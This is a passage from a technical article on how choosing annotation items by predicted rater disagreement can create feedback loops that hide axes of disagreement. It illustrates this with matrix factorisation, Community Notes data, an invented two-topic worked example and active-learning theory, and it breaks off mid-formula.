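# Feedback loops when items are chosen for annotation by predicted rater disagreement

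## Learning axes of disagreement from selected items

In active learning, a machine-learning program chooses which data people label, usually to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. Some annotation projects use the idea instead to learn how people differ. They ask many raters to judge prompts, chatbot responses, political statements or essays, and then try to describe the raters' differences with a few axes, such as left to right or cautious to permissive. Because labels from many people are expensive, these projects may send raters the items on which their current model predicts the most disagreement.

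That choice can create a feedback loop. The model predicts wide splits where earlier labels have already revealed a contrast, new labels go to those items, and the refitted model describes the same contrast more sharply. Contrasts that the early labels missed receive few labels or none. The project may end with a short list of axes that looks complete partly because raters never labelled the items that would have changed it.

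### The table of raters by items

The axes are learned from a table with one row per rater and one column per item, where an item is whatever the rater judges. Most cells are empty. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) reports data from Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. After the first 45 weeks of the pilot, there were 15,368 notes, 7,544 raters and about 160,000 ratings, so roughly one cell in 720 was filled. Even after dropping the most sparsely rated notes and raters, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, had 2.33 million notes, 1.07 million raters and 212.9 million ratings, which filled under 0.01% of the cells.

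Matrix factorisation fills the gaps. It gives every rater a weight on each axis, which is where that person stands, and every item a loading on each axis, which is how strongly the item brings out the differences along it. The model of a single judgement is then:

judgement = item baseline + sum over axes of (rater weight × item loading) + noise

The model's basis is the small set of axes it uses. Wojcik and colleagues add a term for how lenient each rater is, and they learn the weights from the ratings alone, without data on anyone's party or background. When an item's loading is far from zero in either direction, votes on it vary a lot by viewpoint, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains for Community Notes. Some reward models for language models have the same structure.

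A small invented example shows the arithmetic. Three people rate four items on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rater (weight) | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (+1) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben (0) | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Cara (−1) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Item baseline | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Item loading | +2 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

One axis accounts for all twelve ratings. For example, Ana's rating of item 4 is 4 + (1 × −2) = 2. If Cara had skipped item 4, the model could still predict her rating. Ben's rating gives the baseline of 4, Ana's gives the loading of −2, and Cara's weight of −1 then gives 4 + (−1 × −2) = 6.

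If we add a fifth item that Ana rates 5, Ben 2 and Cara 5, then Ana and Cara agree even though they are at opposite ends of the axis, and Ben, in the middle, is the outlier. No loading on the existing axis can produce this pattern. A one-axis fit gives the item a loading of zero and treats the split as noise. Describing the split correctly requires a second axis, on which Ana and Cara have weight +1 and Ben has weight −2. The table contains no evidence of that axis until someone labels this item or one like it.

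Something similar happens in real data from Community Notes, whose models use a single axis. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the shared base model with two axes, the typical error on held-out ratings fell from 0.3085 to 0.2899, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a third axis reduced it by only another 0.0008. They interpret the larger of the two axes as left versus right and the other as trust in institutions. In the one-axis fit, notes that divide raters by institutional trust but hardly by politics appear weakly polarised and lower in appeal, much as the fifth item above appears to have no systematic split.

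With two or more axes, the solution is not unique because rotating the axes together leaves every prediction unchanged. Two fits can therefore make the same predictions with different axes. Analysts need a convention to choose among the rotations, and a common one puts the largest source of disagreement first.

### Why projects look for divisive items

Item 3 in the table is no help in learning how Ana, Ben and Cara differ, since all three gave it a 2. Designers of recommender systems have long held the same view. Items everybody likes are typically less informative about a user's tastes than controversial ones, according to *Batch versus Sequential Active Learning for Recommender Systems* (2022).

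Annotation is expensive. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 people in five countries took part in building the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of preferences about chatbot responses, and that the vendor's rates ranged from $28 to $90 an hour. Learning about disagreement also requires more labels than ordinary training. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) points out that modelling the spread of answers takes many raters on the same items, and that the spread alone does not show who disagrees or why. To find an axis of disagreement, a project needs the same people to rate several items, so that it can look for patterns across their answers.

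Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, faced this problem when they studied how people judge the harmfulness of prompts to AI systems. They generated 62,612 prompts. Having 100 people rate each one would have required more than six million labels, so they selected 150 prompts and collected all 15,000 ratings. They aimed for 64% of the selected prompts to fall in the three middle grades of an eleven-step harm scale, where they hoped to find borderline cases. People did disagree more about prompts of middling to high harm. The selection was also spread evenly over kinds of harmful action, effect and value. Li and colleagues selected prompts only once, without refitting a model and selecting again, so no feedback loop could form.

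*Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (Zhang, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) uses the same kind of model to predict the answers that survey respondents did not give. In simulations on the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Survey, five actively chosen questions predicted the missing answers about as well as ten random ones.

### The labelling cycle

Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes the standard arrangement, which starts from a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled items. Applied to axes of disagreement, it runs as follows:

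1. Collect ratings on a seed set of items.
2. Fit the rater weights and item loadings.
3. Score every remaining item in the pool with a selection rule.
4. Send the top-scoring items to raters.
5. Add the new ratings, refit, and return to the scoring step until the budget runs out.

The case for the cycle is strong in ordinary classification. In a toy problem with two classes, Settles trained one classifier on 30 random labels and another on 30 labels chosen where the classifier was least certain. Accuracy was 0.7 with the random labels and 0.9 with the chosen ones. But every point had one correct label, and the task was to find a boundary between two known classes. A project that wants to learn how many ways people differ does not know those ways in advance.

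An unlabelled item has no ratings from which to estimate a loading, so scoring it takes an extra step. One option is to collect a few ratings on every item, and another is to predict the score from the item's text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) trains a regression model on features of each item to predict the variance of its ratings, then checks, among other things, whether the predicted ranking of items matches the true one. Either way, the quality of the score depends on the labels collected so far.

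Regularisation also contributes to the feedback loop. The fitting procedure penalises large weights and loadings to keep the model from overfitting to a few ratings. In the Community Notes model, the penalty is fixed for each note while the evidence grows with the number of ratings, so, as Andreou and Sirivianos point out, estimates for sparsely rated notes end up closer to zero. This is sensible for prediction, but when the predictions are used to select items, an item with little evidence gets a small loading and therefore a small predicted split, which puts it near the bottom of the queue for more ratings.

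### Three selection rules

Three different rules go under the name of "disagreement", and the argument about feedback loops applies to them very unequally.

To select items by highest predicted disagreement between people, the project computes the spread of ratings that the fitted model implies for each item and queries the items with the widest spread. With one axis, the predicted variance, excluding noise, is the squared loading times the variance of the rater weights. With several uncorrelated axes, it is the sum of these products. In its simplest form, this selection method is a plug-in rule, which treats the current estimates as true and ignores their uncertainty. Recommender systems use a cruder measure, the variance of an item's existing ratings. *Breaking the Cold-Start Barrier* (2025) lists it among nine scores for choosing what a new user should rate.

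In query by committee, the project fits several models that are all compatible with the labels so far and queries the items on which their predictions differ most. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) compares this with a milder method that requests a label whenever any two classifiers still compatible with the labels differ on an item, without ranking items by how much they differ. The models can agree about an item on which people disagree. For example, if every model predicts that Ana will give item 1 four points more than Cara, they agree on that difference, so query by committee would not prioritize the item because of it.

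The remaining rule selects the item with the highest expected information about the model's parameters. Houlsby and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave it a widely used form:

expected information = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy of the answer if the parameters were known

Entropy measures how unpredictable an answer is. The subtraction removes the unpredictability that would remain even for someone who knew the parameters. Suppose raters answer yes or no, and every plausible setting of the parameters implies that half of them will say yes. The answer of a randomly drawn rater has an entropy of one bit. Knowing the parameters would remove none of it, so the expected information from one label is zero. Suppose instead that half of the plausible settings imply a unanimous yes and the other half a unanimous no.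 The answer again has an entropy of one bit, but knowing the parameters would remove all of it, so the expected information from one label is one bit.

Rater disagreement is distinct from model uncertainty. When raters predictably split in half, disagreement is at its maximum and model uncertainty is absent. Model uncertainty is at its maximum, with no disagreement, when raters are sure to be unanimous but the model cannot predict which answer they will choose. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that high entropy may come from a subjective task rather than model uncertainty, which makes the classic practice of querying high-entropy items unsuitable for such tasks. Rater disagreement can also come from ambiguous instructions, inattention or error, as *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) notes.

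In Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, the method introduced by Houlsby and colleagues, "disagreement" means disagreement between settings of the parameters rather than between raters. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that the same quantity is also known as expected information gain and, in one common version, as query by committee. A committee rule and an information rule may well pick identical items, but a rule that selects items on which people are likely to disagree serves a different purpose.

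Choosing the item with the widest predicted split is the right approach when there is a single axis, the loadings are known, and the project wants to place a new rater on that axis. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, each answer then adds precision in proportion to the squared loading, so the item with the widest predicted split is also the most informative. With several axes, the two criteria lead to different choices. Their rule, which minimises the remaining uncertainty about a respondent's weights, favours questions roughly at right angles to those already asked, whereas a rule based on predicted spread can repeatedly select the same contrast.

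An information rule does not offer complete protection either. Zhang and colleagues treated the question loadings as fixed because they had learned them from abundant earlier data. They add that some exploration is preferable when the loadings are uncertain, as they are in a project where the axes are still unknown. Information about the parameters of a one-axis model is also of limited use for finding an axis that the model cannot represent.

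### The claim as four links

The suspected feedback loop has four links: labels concentrate on some items, other items get too few labels, the learned basis looks compact, and the basis looks stable. No published study seems to have followed all four on axes of value disagreement, and evidence for one link is not evidence for the next.

Label concentration means that a growing share of the budget goes to items with large loadings on axes already found. It follows almost directly from a plug-in rule that selects items on which raters are predicted to split. It is not harmful in itself, because these are good items to label if the known axes are the only ones.

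Starvation is a shortage of annotations elsewhere in the pool, and focusing on known contrasts does not always cause it. A project could spend half its budget on those contrasts and still cover the rest of the pool well with the other half. Starvation occurs when items that would reveal a missing axis score low on the known axes, as the fifth item in the example does, and no other part of the procedure selects them for annotation.

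Apparent compactness means that the fitted model needs fewer axes than the judgements of the whole pool would require. It can also arise without selection by a model. Andreou and Sirivianos recall a finding by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks that when parties in a legislature are strongly polarised, votes line up along the party split, and one dimension fits well even if the members differ on several underlying issues. The number of axes recovered then reflects what came to a vote and under what pressure. An annotation project that chooses its own items has similar control over what is judged. A few axes may also be enough for the whole pool, and the selected labels alone may not be sufficient to distinguish this case from apparent compactness.

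Apparent stability means that the axes barely move between refits or resamples of the data, although a different set of items would move them. Successive refits share most of their labels, so some agreement is guaranteed. The Community Notes data give some indication of how much axes that are stable under resampling can still depend on the items, though no model chose which notes people rated there. When Andreou and Sirivianos resampled their notes 400 times, the main axis moved by only 0.14 degrees. When they refitted the model on eight topics, leaving out COVID and Ukraine, raters' positions on the main axis correlated at 0.63 with those from the full fit, and the other axis did not clearly match either of the original two (absolute correlation of 0.26 with each). The comparison is rough because the eight-topic fit used about a fifth as many ratings, and its two axes were so close in strength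 that their rotation was poorly determined. Still, resampling uses only notes already in the dataset, so a small shift under resampling is no evidence of how the axes would change with other notes.

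## A worked example of the loop

The example below and its numbers are invented. It shows how a plug-in rule can produce all four links of the feedback loop, from label concentration to apparent stability. How often this happens in real projects is an empirical question.

### The set-up

A project has a pool of 1,000 political statements, 500 about taxes (A items) and 500 about farm animals (B items). Raters' judgements differ along two axes, A and B. Each A item has a loading of 1 on axis A and 0 on axis B, and each B item has the reverse. Rater weights on the two axes are independent, so a person's view of taxes doesn't predict their view of farm animals. The weights have a variance of 1 on each axis, so the two topics divide people equally.

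The seed set has 18 A items and 2 B items. Each further query sends one item to the whole panel of raters. The model estimates a single loading for each topic, and regularisation pulls the estimate towards zero when labels are few:

estimated loading = n / (n + 8)

The estimated loading for a topic with n labelled items is n/(n + 8), which approaches the true value of 1 as n grows. Topic A has 18 labelled items, so its estimate is 18/26, or 0.69. Topic B has two, so its estimate is 2/10, or 0.20. Since the rater weights have a variance of 1, the predicted disagreement on an item is the square of its estimated loading. The predicted disagreement is therefore 0.48 for items on A and 0.04 for items on B.

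The set-up is simpler than a real project. It treats the raters' weights and the topic of every item as already known, and no item touches both topics. The estimates depend only on the number of labels, without the random error that real labels would add. The model also starts with both axes, whereas a real project would first have to discover axis B.

### One hundred queries

The plug-in rule selects an A item for the first query because predicted disagreement is 0.48 for A items and 0.04 for B items. The resulting label raises the prediction for the remaining A items to 0.50. The prediction for B items stays at 0.04 because only a label on a B item can change it, so the second query and all later ones also go to A items.

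| Queries made | A items labelled | B items labelled | Predicted disagreement, A | Predicted disagreement, B | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 28 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 68 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 118 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 1.03 |

By the end, the labels are going to A items, where they are least useful. Labeling one more A item would raise A's estimated loading by 0.0005, while labeling one more B item would raise B's by 0.07. The true disagreement on a B item is 1, 25 times the model's prediction.

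The rule would still query an A item first even if B items were more divisive. Suppose B's true loading were 3, so that raters' judgements of B items had nine times the variance of their judgements of A items. The seed set would then give B an estimated loading of 0.6, still below A's 0.69. The rule would query a B item first only if B's true loading exceeded about 3.5.

The closest formal parallel is *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), which models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The officer chooses an area at random, with probability proportional to its recorded incidents, and any crime found there is added to the record. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the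 higher rate eventually gets all the visits. The paper also runs the model on data from Oakland, where the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the police, but its share converged on 100%. Adding crime reports from residents, which arrive regardless of where the officer goes, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Unlike the plug-in rule, the officer chooses at random, so the less-visited area always has some chance of a visit. With starting counts of 18 and 2 and equal rates, the first area's long-run share would average 90%, the same as its starting share. The plug-in rule always takes the highest-scoring item, which turns a 90% share of the seed set into 100% of the queries. If the project chose topics at random in proportion to predicted disagreement, B would have about an 8% chance of the first query, and every B label would raise B's chances.

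### Effective dimension

The last column of the table comes from a formula that the literature usually calls the participation ratio:

effective dimension = (sum of the variances along the axes)² / (sum of their squares)

Each labelled A item adds 1 to the variance along axis A, and each labelled B item adds 1 along axis B. After 100 plug-in queries the variances are 118 and 2, so A accounts for 98% of the total. The effective dimension is 120² / (118² + 2²) = 14,400 / 13,928, or 1.03. In the whole pool the variances are 500 and 500, so the effective dimension is 2. If the project had drawn its 100 queries at random, it would have about 68 A items and 52 B items, and an effective dimension of about 1.97.

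The measure is useful because a plain count of axes gives an axis with almost no variance the same weight as any other. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes a ten-dimensional model in which the first two dimensions capture 95% of the variance, so its effective dimension can reasonably be called close to two. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) applies the measure to survey data, using 15 outcomes from 12,442 respondents. A value of 15 would mean that variation was spread evenly over all the components, and a value of 1 would mean that all the answers moved together.

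How compact the basis looks depends partly on the measure. A plain count still gives two axes for the labelled set in the example, because the set contains two B items. Another common measure, the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, gives 1.09. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the participation ratio, which is 1.03 here, can never exceed this entropy-based figure. An analyst could therefore report 2, 1.09 or 1.03 for the same labels, and only 2 matches the pool.

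Applying the fitted model to the whole pool does not solve the problem, because the model's loading for B is still wrong. The model predicts a variance of 0.88 for each of the 500 A items and 0.04 for each of the 500 B items, which gives an effective dimension of 1.09 even though the pool has equal numbers of both kinds.

Small samples also lower the estimate, whether or not anyone selected the items. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, studied tables of neural activity with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron. Under some simplifying assumptions, they found that

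1 / estimated dimension ≈ 1 / rows + 1 / columns + 1 / true dimension

With 200 rows, 100 columns and a true dimension of 50, the formula gives an estimate of about 29. Chun and colleagues derive a correction, but it assumes that the rows and columns are drawn independently and uniformly at random. The labels in the example violate that assumption. With only two axes and 120 labelled items, most of the shortfall from 2 to 1.03 comes from selection. Chun and colleagues also show how to weight a sample whose mix differs from the target population's. Weighting could bring the example back to 2, but half of the result would then depend on two B items.

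### Why ordinary checks miss the gap

Suppose the project tests stability by randomly splitting its 120 labelled items into two halves of 60. Only two B items exist, so each half has at least 58 A items, and axis A is the leading axis in both halves however the items are split. In about half of all splits, one half has no B items and therefore no evidence of a second axis.

A balanced labelled set would do worse on this test. With 60 A items and 60 B items, about 86% of random splits would put more A items in one half and more B items in the other, so the halves would have different leading axes. This difference is harmless because the two axes are equally strong, but a team that prefers stable leading axes would favour the unbalanced labels.

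Held-out labels have the same weakness if they come from the same stream. If the project holds out 12 of its 120 labelled items as a test set, there is an 81% chance that none of them is a B item. Ignoring noise, the fitted model's average squared error is 0.004 on A items and 0.64 on B items. This averages to 0.015 over the labelled set and 0.32 over the pool, about 22 times as much. The held-out items can therefore be used to measure error accurately only on the kind of item that the rule selects.

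The problem is familiar from ordinary active learning. *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (2019) compares cross-validation on 30 selected items with a separate evaluation set, and finds that cross-validation can be too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on how the selection strategy biases the sample. In the worked example it is too optimistic because the rule keeps selecting items on the topic that the model already predicts well. *Active Testing* (2021) argues that the bias from active selection does far more harm in test data than in training data. A model trained on a lopsided sample can still be usable, but testing it on one gives a wrong estimate of its performance.

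### Adding uncertainty to the score

The plug-in rule treats 0.20 as B's loading, although it comes from only two items. A more careful rule would allow for the possibility that the true loading is much larger. When a quantity is uncertain, its expected square is the square of its mean plus its variance:

expected squared loading = (estimated loading)² + posterior variance

The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the labels so far. It depends on the prior variance, which is how widely the project expected loadings to vary before it saw any labels, and on the noise variance, which is how far one labelled item's measured loading tends to fall from the truth. In this model:

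posterior variance = noise variance / (n + noise variance / prior variance)

With a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 8, the posterior variance is 0.31 for A and 0.80 for B. The scores become 0.48 + 0.31 = 0.79 for A and 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84 for B, so the first query goes to a B item and the loop does not start.

With a prior variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 2, the scores are 0.56 for A and 0.24 for B, so A gets the query. The ratio of noise variance to prior variance is 8 in both projects, so the estimated loadings are the same and a plug-in rule would make the same choice in both. But the second project's prior more strongly favored small loadings. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so the true loading of 1 is two standard deviations from zero. If the ratio stays at 8, B gets the first query only when the prior variance is above about 0.89.

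Even with the more generous prior, the protection lasts for only two queries. B's score falls to 0.80 after the first and to 0.778 after the second, which is below A's 0.787, so the rule switches to A. A's score rises with every new label, so B gets no more queries, and the labelled set ends up with 116 A items and 4 B items. A topic's score drops over its first few labels because they remove uncertainty faster than they raise the estimated loading. In the example, the score falls until the topic has eight labels and then rises, but B never gets more than four.

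| Selection rule, 100 queries | A items labelled | B items labelled | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 118 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Mean plus variance, one item at a time | 116 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Mean plus variance, one batch of 100 | 18 | 102 | 1.34 |
| Random (on average) | 68 | 52 | 1.97 |
| Posterior variance alone | 60 | 60 | 2.00 |

*The three rules that use posterior variance assume a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 8.*

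A rule that uses only posterior variance always chooses the topic with fewer labels. It sends 16 queries to B, after which both topics have 18 labels, and then alternates. Unlike the mean-plus-variance score, it does not use predicted disagreement.

The result also depends on the weight given to uncertainty. Some rules score an option by its upper confidence bound, which is its estimate plus a margin for uncertainty. If the margin is two posterior standard deviations, B scores 1.99 and A scores 1.80, and each again ends up with 60 labels. If the margin is one standard deviation, A scores 1.25 and B scores 1.09, and the rule does not return to B until the A items run out.

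Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, found in simulation that such a margin slowed narrowing without stopping it. Their recommender showed a user five items at a time for 5,000 steps. An upper-confidence-bound rule and Thompson sampling, which chooses according to random draws from the current beliefs, both narrowed the selection more slowly than rules that knew the user's interests exactly. But under every rule except random choice, the items shown soon narrowed to the five that the user's clicks reinforced most. The comparison with annotation is loose because each click changed the simulated user's interests, whereas in the example raters' views stay fixed and only the project's knowledge of them is lopsided.

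Random error in the labels, which the example leaves out, could also keep the loop from favouring A. If each labelled item has noise with a variance of 8, B's squared estimate would exceed A's at the first query in about a quarter of runs, so the plug-in rule would begin with B. With a noise variance of 2, this would happen in about one run in twenty. Beginning with B may correct the imbalance or start the same loop in B's favour.

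### A model with only one axis

All of these uncertainty rules rely on the model having a parameter for B's loading on axis B. If the project instead fits a single axis, that axis is A, because 18 of the 20 seed items are about taxes. The only uncertainty left about farm-animal statements is then how strongly they load on axis A.

The true loading of B items on axis A is zero, so the estimate is zero and the posterior variance is 0.80. Under the mean-plus-variance rule, B scores 0.80, just above A's 0.79, so the project labels one B item. Raters split on it, but the model treats the split as noise, as it did with Ana, Ben and Cara's fifth item. The estimate stays at zero and the posterior variance falls, which lowers B's score to 0.73, and the queries then go to A. More labels on B items would reveal axis B only if there were enough of them to pull the single axis away from A, or if the project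 added another axis.

*Exploration-exploitation trade-off for continuous-time episodic reinforcement learning with linear-convex models* (2021) gives a similar case from control theory. An agent steers a system with two controls and always acts on its current estimate of their effects. If it starts by estimating that the second control has no effect, it never uses that control and so never gets the data that would correct the estimate. Trying the second control once would help, because the agent already has a parameter for it, whereas correcting a one-axis model requires a new parameter as well as new data. Proofs about misspecified models show that this kind of failure is not limited to this example.

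### Conditions that strengthen or weaken the loop

**Seed composition.** If the project drew 20 items at random from this pool, a seed set as lopsided as 18 to 2 would arise only about four times in 10,000. It is more likely when people choose the first items themselves and pick familiar controversies. But a much smaller imbalance can also lead the plug-in rule to send every query to one topic. If the seed set has 11 A items and 9 B items, A's predicted disagreement is 0.34 and B's is 0.28, so all 100 queries go to A, and the effective dimension ends at 1.16. Only about 18% of random seed sets would split exactly 10 to 10, and in those, whichever topic got the first query would also get the other 99.

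Results from other fields suggest that real systems are often less sensitive than this. *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies* (2019) tested ways of choosing the first documents in legal review, where a model helps lawyers find relevant files. The choice had a very modest effect overall, especially after many rounds. It mattered most for the strategy that reviews the top-scored documents first, which is the closest to a plug-in rule, and in a collection where only 3.6% of the documents were relevant. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites one study in which different seed sets made no difference. But *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) points out that different starting sets can lead to different final parameters no matter how many labels follow, and recommends a sufficiently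 large seed set. The failure is known as the "missed cluster effect", in which active learning neglects a class or a cluster within one. *DEUCE* (2025) traces it to work on text classification by Schütze and others in 2006. All of these studies concern categories defined in advance, so they are relevant to concentration and starvation but don't address the number of axes.

Stronger regularisation puts the less-labelled topic at a greater disadvantage. With a shrinkage factor of n / (n + 8), B's true loading had to be about 3.5 times A's before B got the first query. With a weaker penalty, n / (n + 2), it would have to be 1.8 times A's. Without any penalty, both estimates would equal 1 in this noise-free example, and the topics would tie. In practice, removing the penalty would make B's estimate unreliable, because it would depend entirely on two noisy labels.

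**Features shared between topics.** The two topics in the example have nothing in common, so labels on one give no information about the other. If we add 100 statements about taxes on meat, each with a loading of 1 on both axes, their predicted disagreement is 0.48 + 0.04 = 0.52, which puts them at the top of the queue. After 100 queries, the project has 118 items relevant to A and 102 relevant to B.

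The effective dimension of the labelled set also depends on how the shared items combine the axes. If people who favour low taxes and people who favour lenient farming rules always fall on the same side of these items, the items mostly measure the sum of the two views, and the effective dimension is only 1.09. If the two groups fall on opposite sides of half the items, it is 1.99.

The contextual bandit problem is a theoretical counterpart to this loop. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses an option for a new person and sees only the result of that option. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that a greedy rule, which always takes the option that currently looks best, can learn as fast as rules that explore deliberately. For two options, their main condition is that the people for whom a given option looks best still vary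 in every relevant direction, whatever the current estimates are. This variation then takes the place of deliberate exploration. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 datasets. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes greedy selection as poor in a wide range of problems but remarkably good in some.

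These results are the best reason to doubt that plug-in selection always leads to a loop. But they depend on variety that the decision-maker does not control, and an annotation project chooses its own items. Bastani and colleagues mention a case closer to the example, in which customers do not vary and the seller always charges the price that currently looks best. With some probability, the seller settles permanently on a bad price, because sales at that price provide no information that would correct the mistake.

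Projects usually send items to raters in batches, and the simplest method takes the top-scoring items all at once. Batching does not affect the plug-in rule in the example, which sends every query to A anyway. Under the mean-plus-variance rule, however, the result depends heavily on batch size. All unlabelled B items start with the same score of 0.84, so a batch of 100 consists entirely of B items. The labelled set ends up with 18 A items and 102 B items, and an effective dimension of 1.34. Five batches of 20 give the same result, because after the first batch B's score has passed its dip and is above A's. With batches of ten, only the first goes to B, and the project ends with 108 A items and 12 B items.

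Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, found that taking the top-scoring items as a batch produced redundant choices and sometimes worse results than random selection. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) explains that each item may be informative by itself, but the method ignores how much the items overlap. Scores also go out of date as labels arrive. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) found that the correlation between item rankings before and after a batch fell as the batch grew. A project cannot easily find its best batch size by trial and error because each trial uses up labels, so *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (2023) recommends testing selection methods across a range of batch sizes beforehand.

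The loop in the example ends when the project runs out of divisive items. The pool contains 482 of these A items outside the seed set, and once the project has labelled them all, only B items remain. The effective dimension is 1.01 at that point, rises to 1.39 after another 100 queries, and returns to 2 when the project has labelled the whole pool.

Legal review often has a budget large enough to reach this stage, because its purpose is to find nearly every relevant document. *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) simulated a method that keeps presenting the documents most likely to be relevant, and found that it achieved high recall on every facet of a topic. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that can start from a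 single relevant document. *FOMO* (2021) ran a similar simulation to check whether the method missed whole topics. The method can present similar documents in runs and so favour some topics for a while, but every topic in the documents it missed also appeared in documents it had found.

These findings are reassuring for projects that can label most of the divisive items in their pool, but projects that learn axes of disagreement rarely can. Li and colleagues, for example, collected ratings on well under 1% of their prompts. New items can delay exhaustion further. If the project keeps adding new tax statements to the pool, the plug-in rule may never reach the statements about farm animals.

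## Proofs and simulations of biased querying

In the worked example, a project with a large enough budget escapes the loop because it runs out of divisive items. In a simple case from ordinary classification, no budget is large enough. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008) describe this case in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, and Dasgupta uses it in *Two faces of active learning* to explain which ways of choosing labels are safe.

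### A boundary that settles in the wrong place

The data are points on a line. Each point has one correct label, plus or minus, and the points fall into four groups.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Minus |
| 2 | 5% | Plus |
| 3 | 5% | Minus in the left half, plus in the right half |
| 4 | 45% | Plus |

The model is a single threshold that labels everything to its left minus and everything to its right plus. The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2 and mislabels only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%.

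The active learner labels a few random points, fits a threshold, and then repeatedly queries the unlabelled point closest to it. With ten random points, there is a 35% chance that they all come from the two outer groups. The learner then has minuses on the far left and pluses on the far right, and it places its first threshold between them, which in this example is inside group 3. A minus there moves the threshold to the right and a plus moves it to the left, but it stays in group 3 and closes in on the middle, where the labels change. At that point the model is wrong on all of group 2, so its error is 5%.

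More labels never correct this, because group 3 always has an unlabelled point closer to the threshold than any point in group 2. This assumes an endless supply of points; in a finite pool, group 3 would eventually run out. The single-threshold model makes the problem worse because it treats every point to the left of a minus as a minus, so the labels from group 3 seem to determine those in group 2 as well.

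This is a clear case of label concentration and starvation. It also resembles apparent stability, since each label moves the threshold less than the one before while the error stays at twice the attainable level. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in data with many dimensions, where there are more places a neglected group can go unnoticed.

The failure requires both selective querying and a model that cannot fit the data. If group 2 were also minus, one threshold could classify every point correctly, and this kind of search would be very efficient. Dasgupta estimates that reaching an error rate of one in a million on such a problem takes labels for about a million randomly chosen points, but only about 20 if each query halves the remaining range.

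### Querying wherever surviving classifiers differ

The milder alternative to query by committee mentioned earlier goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner in 1994 and is called CAL after them. Points arrive in random order, and the program asks for a point's label whenever two classifiers that fit all the labels so far disagree on it. If all such classifiers agree, the program infers the label. Hanneke calls these methods disagreement-based.

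CAL's guarantee holds only if some classifier in the class makes no errors, and the four-group data show why. Suppose a point from the left half of group 3 arrives before any point from group 2. Its minus label eliminates every threshold to its left, including the best one, and CAL then infers minus labels for all of group 2. Group 2 has twice as many points as the left half of group 3, so this happens in one run out of three.

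A later method by Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, known as DHM, fixes this by eliminating a classifier only when its error on the data so far exceeds the lowest error by more than chance could explain. A few minuses in group 3 therefore don't rule out the thresholds further left. Those thresholds still label group 2 differently from the current best threshold, so the program queries points from group 2 when they arrive.

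DHM also keeps every point in the training set, with either a real or an inferred label, so the mix of points doesn't drift away from the population. Some inferred labels are wrong, but DHM infers a label only when all surviving classifiers agree on it, so a wrong one shifts each classifier's measured error by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

The guarantee for DHM assumes that the points are random draws from the population of interest and that the class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It also assumes that the program can find the classifier with the fewest errors on its data, which is computationally intractable for many realistic classes. Practical versions minimise an easier loss instead, and one variant corrects for selection with importance weights. Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound on how far a classifier's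 measured error can differ by chance from its true error is often very loose, so DHM keeps too many classifiers and requests too many labels.

How many labels these methods save depends on the disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes it as a measure of how much of the space is still ambiguous among classifiers with error at most r, relative to r:

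disagreement coefficient = largest value, over all r, of (share of points on which classifiers within distance r of the best one differ) / r

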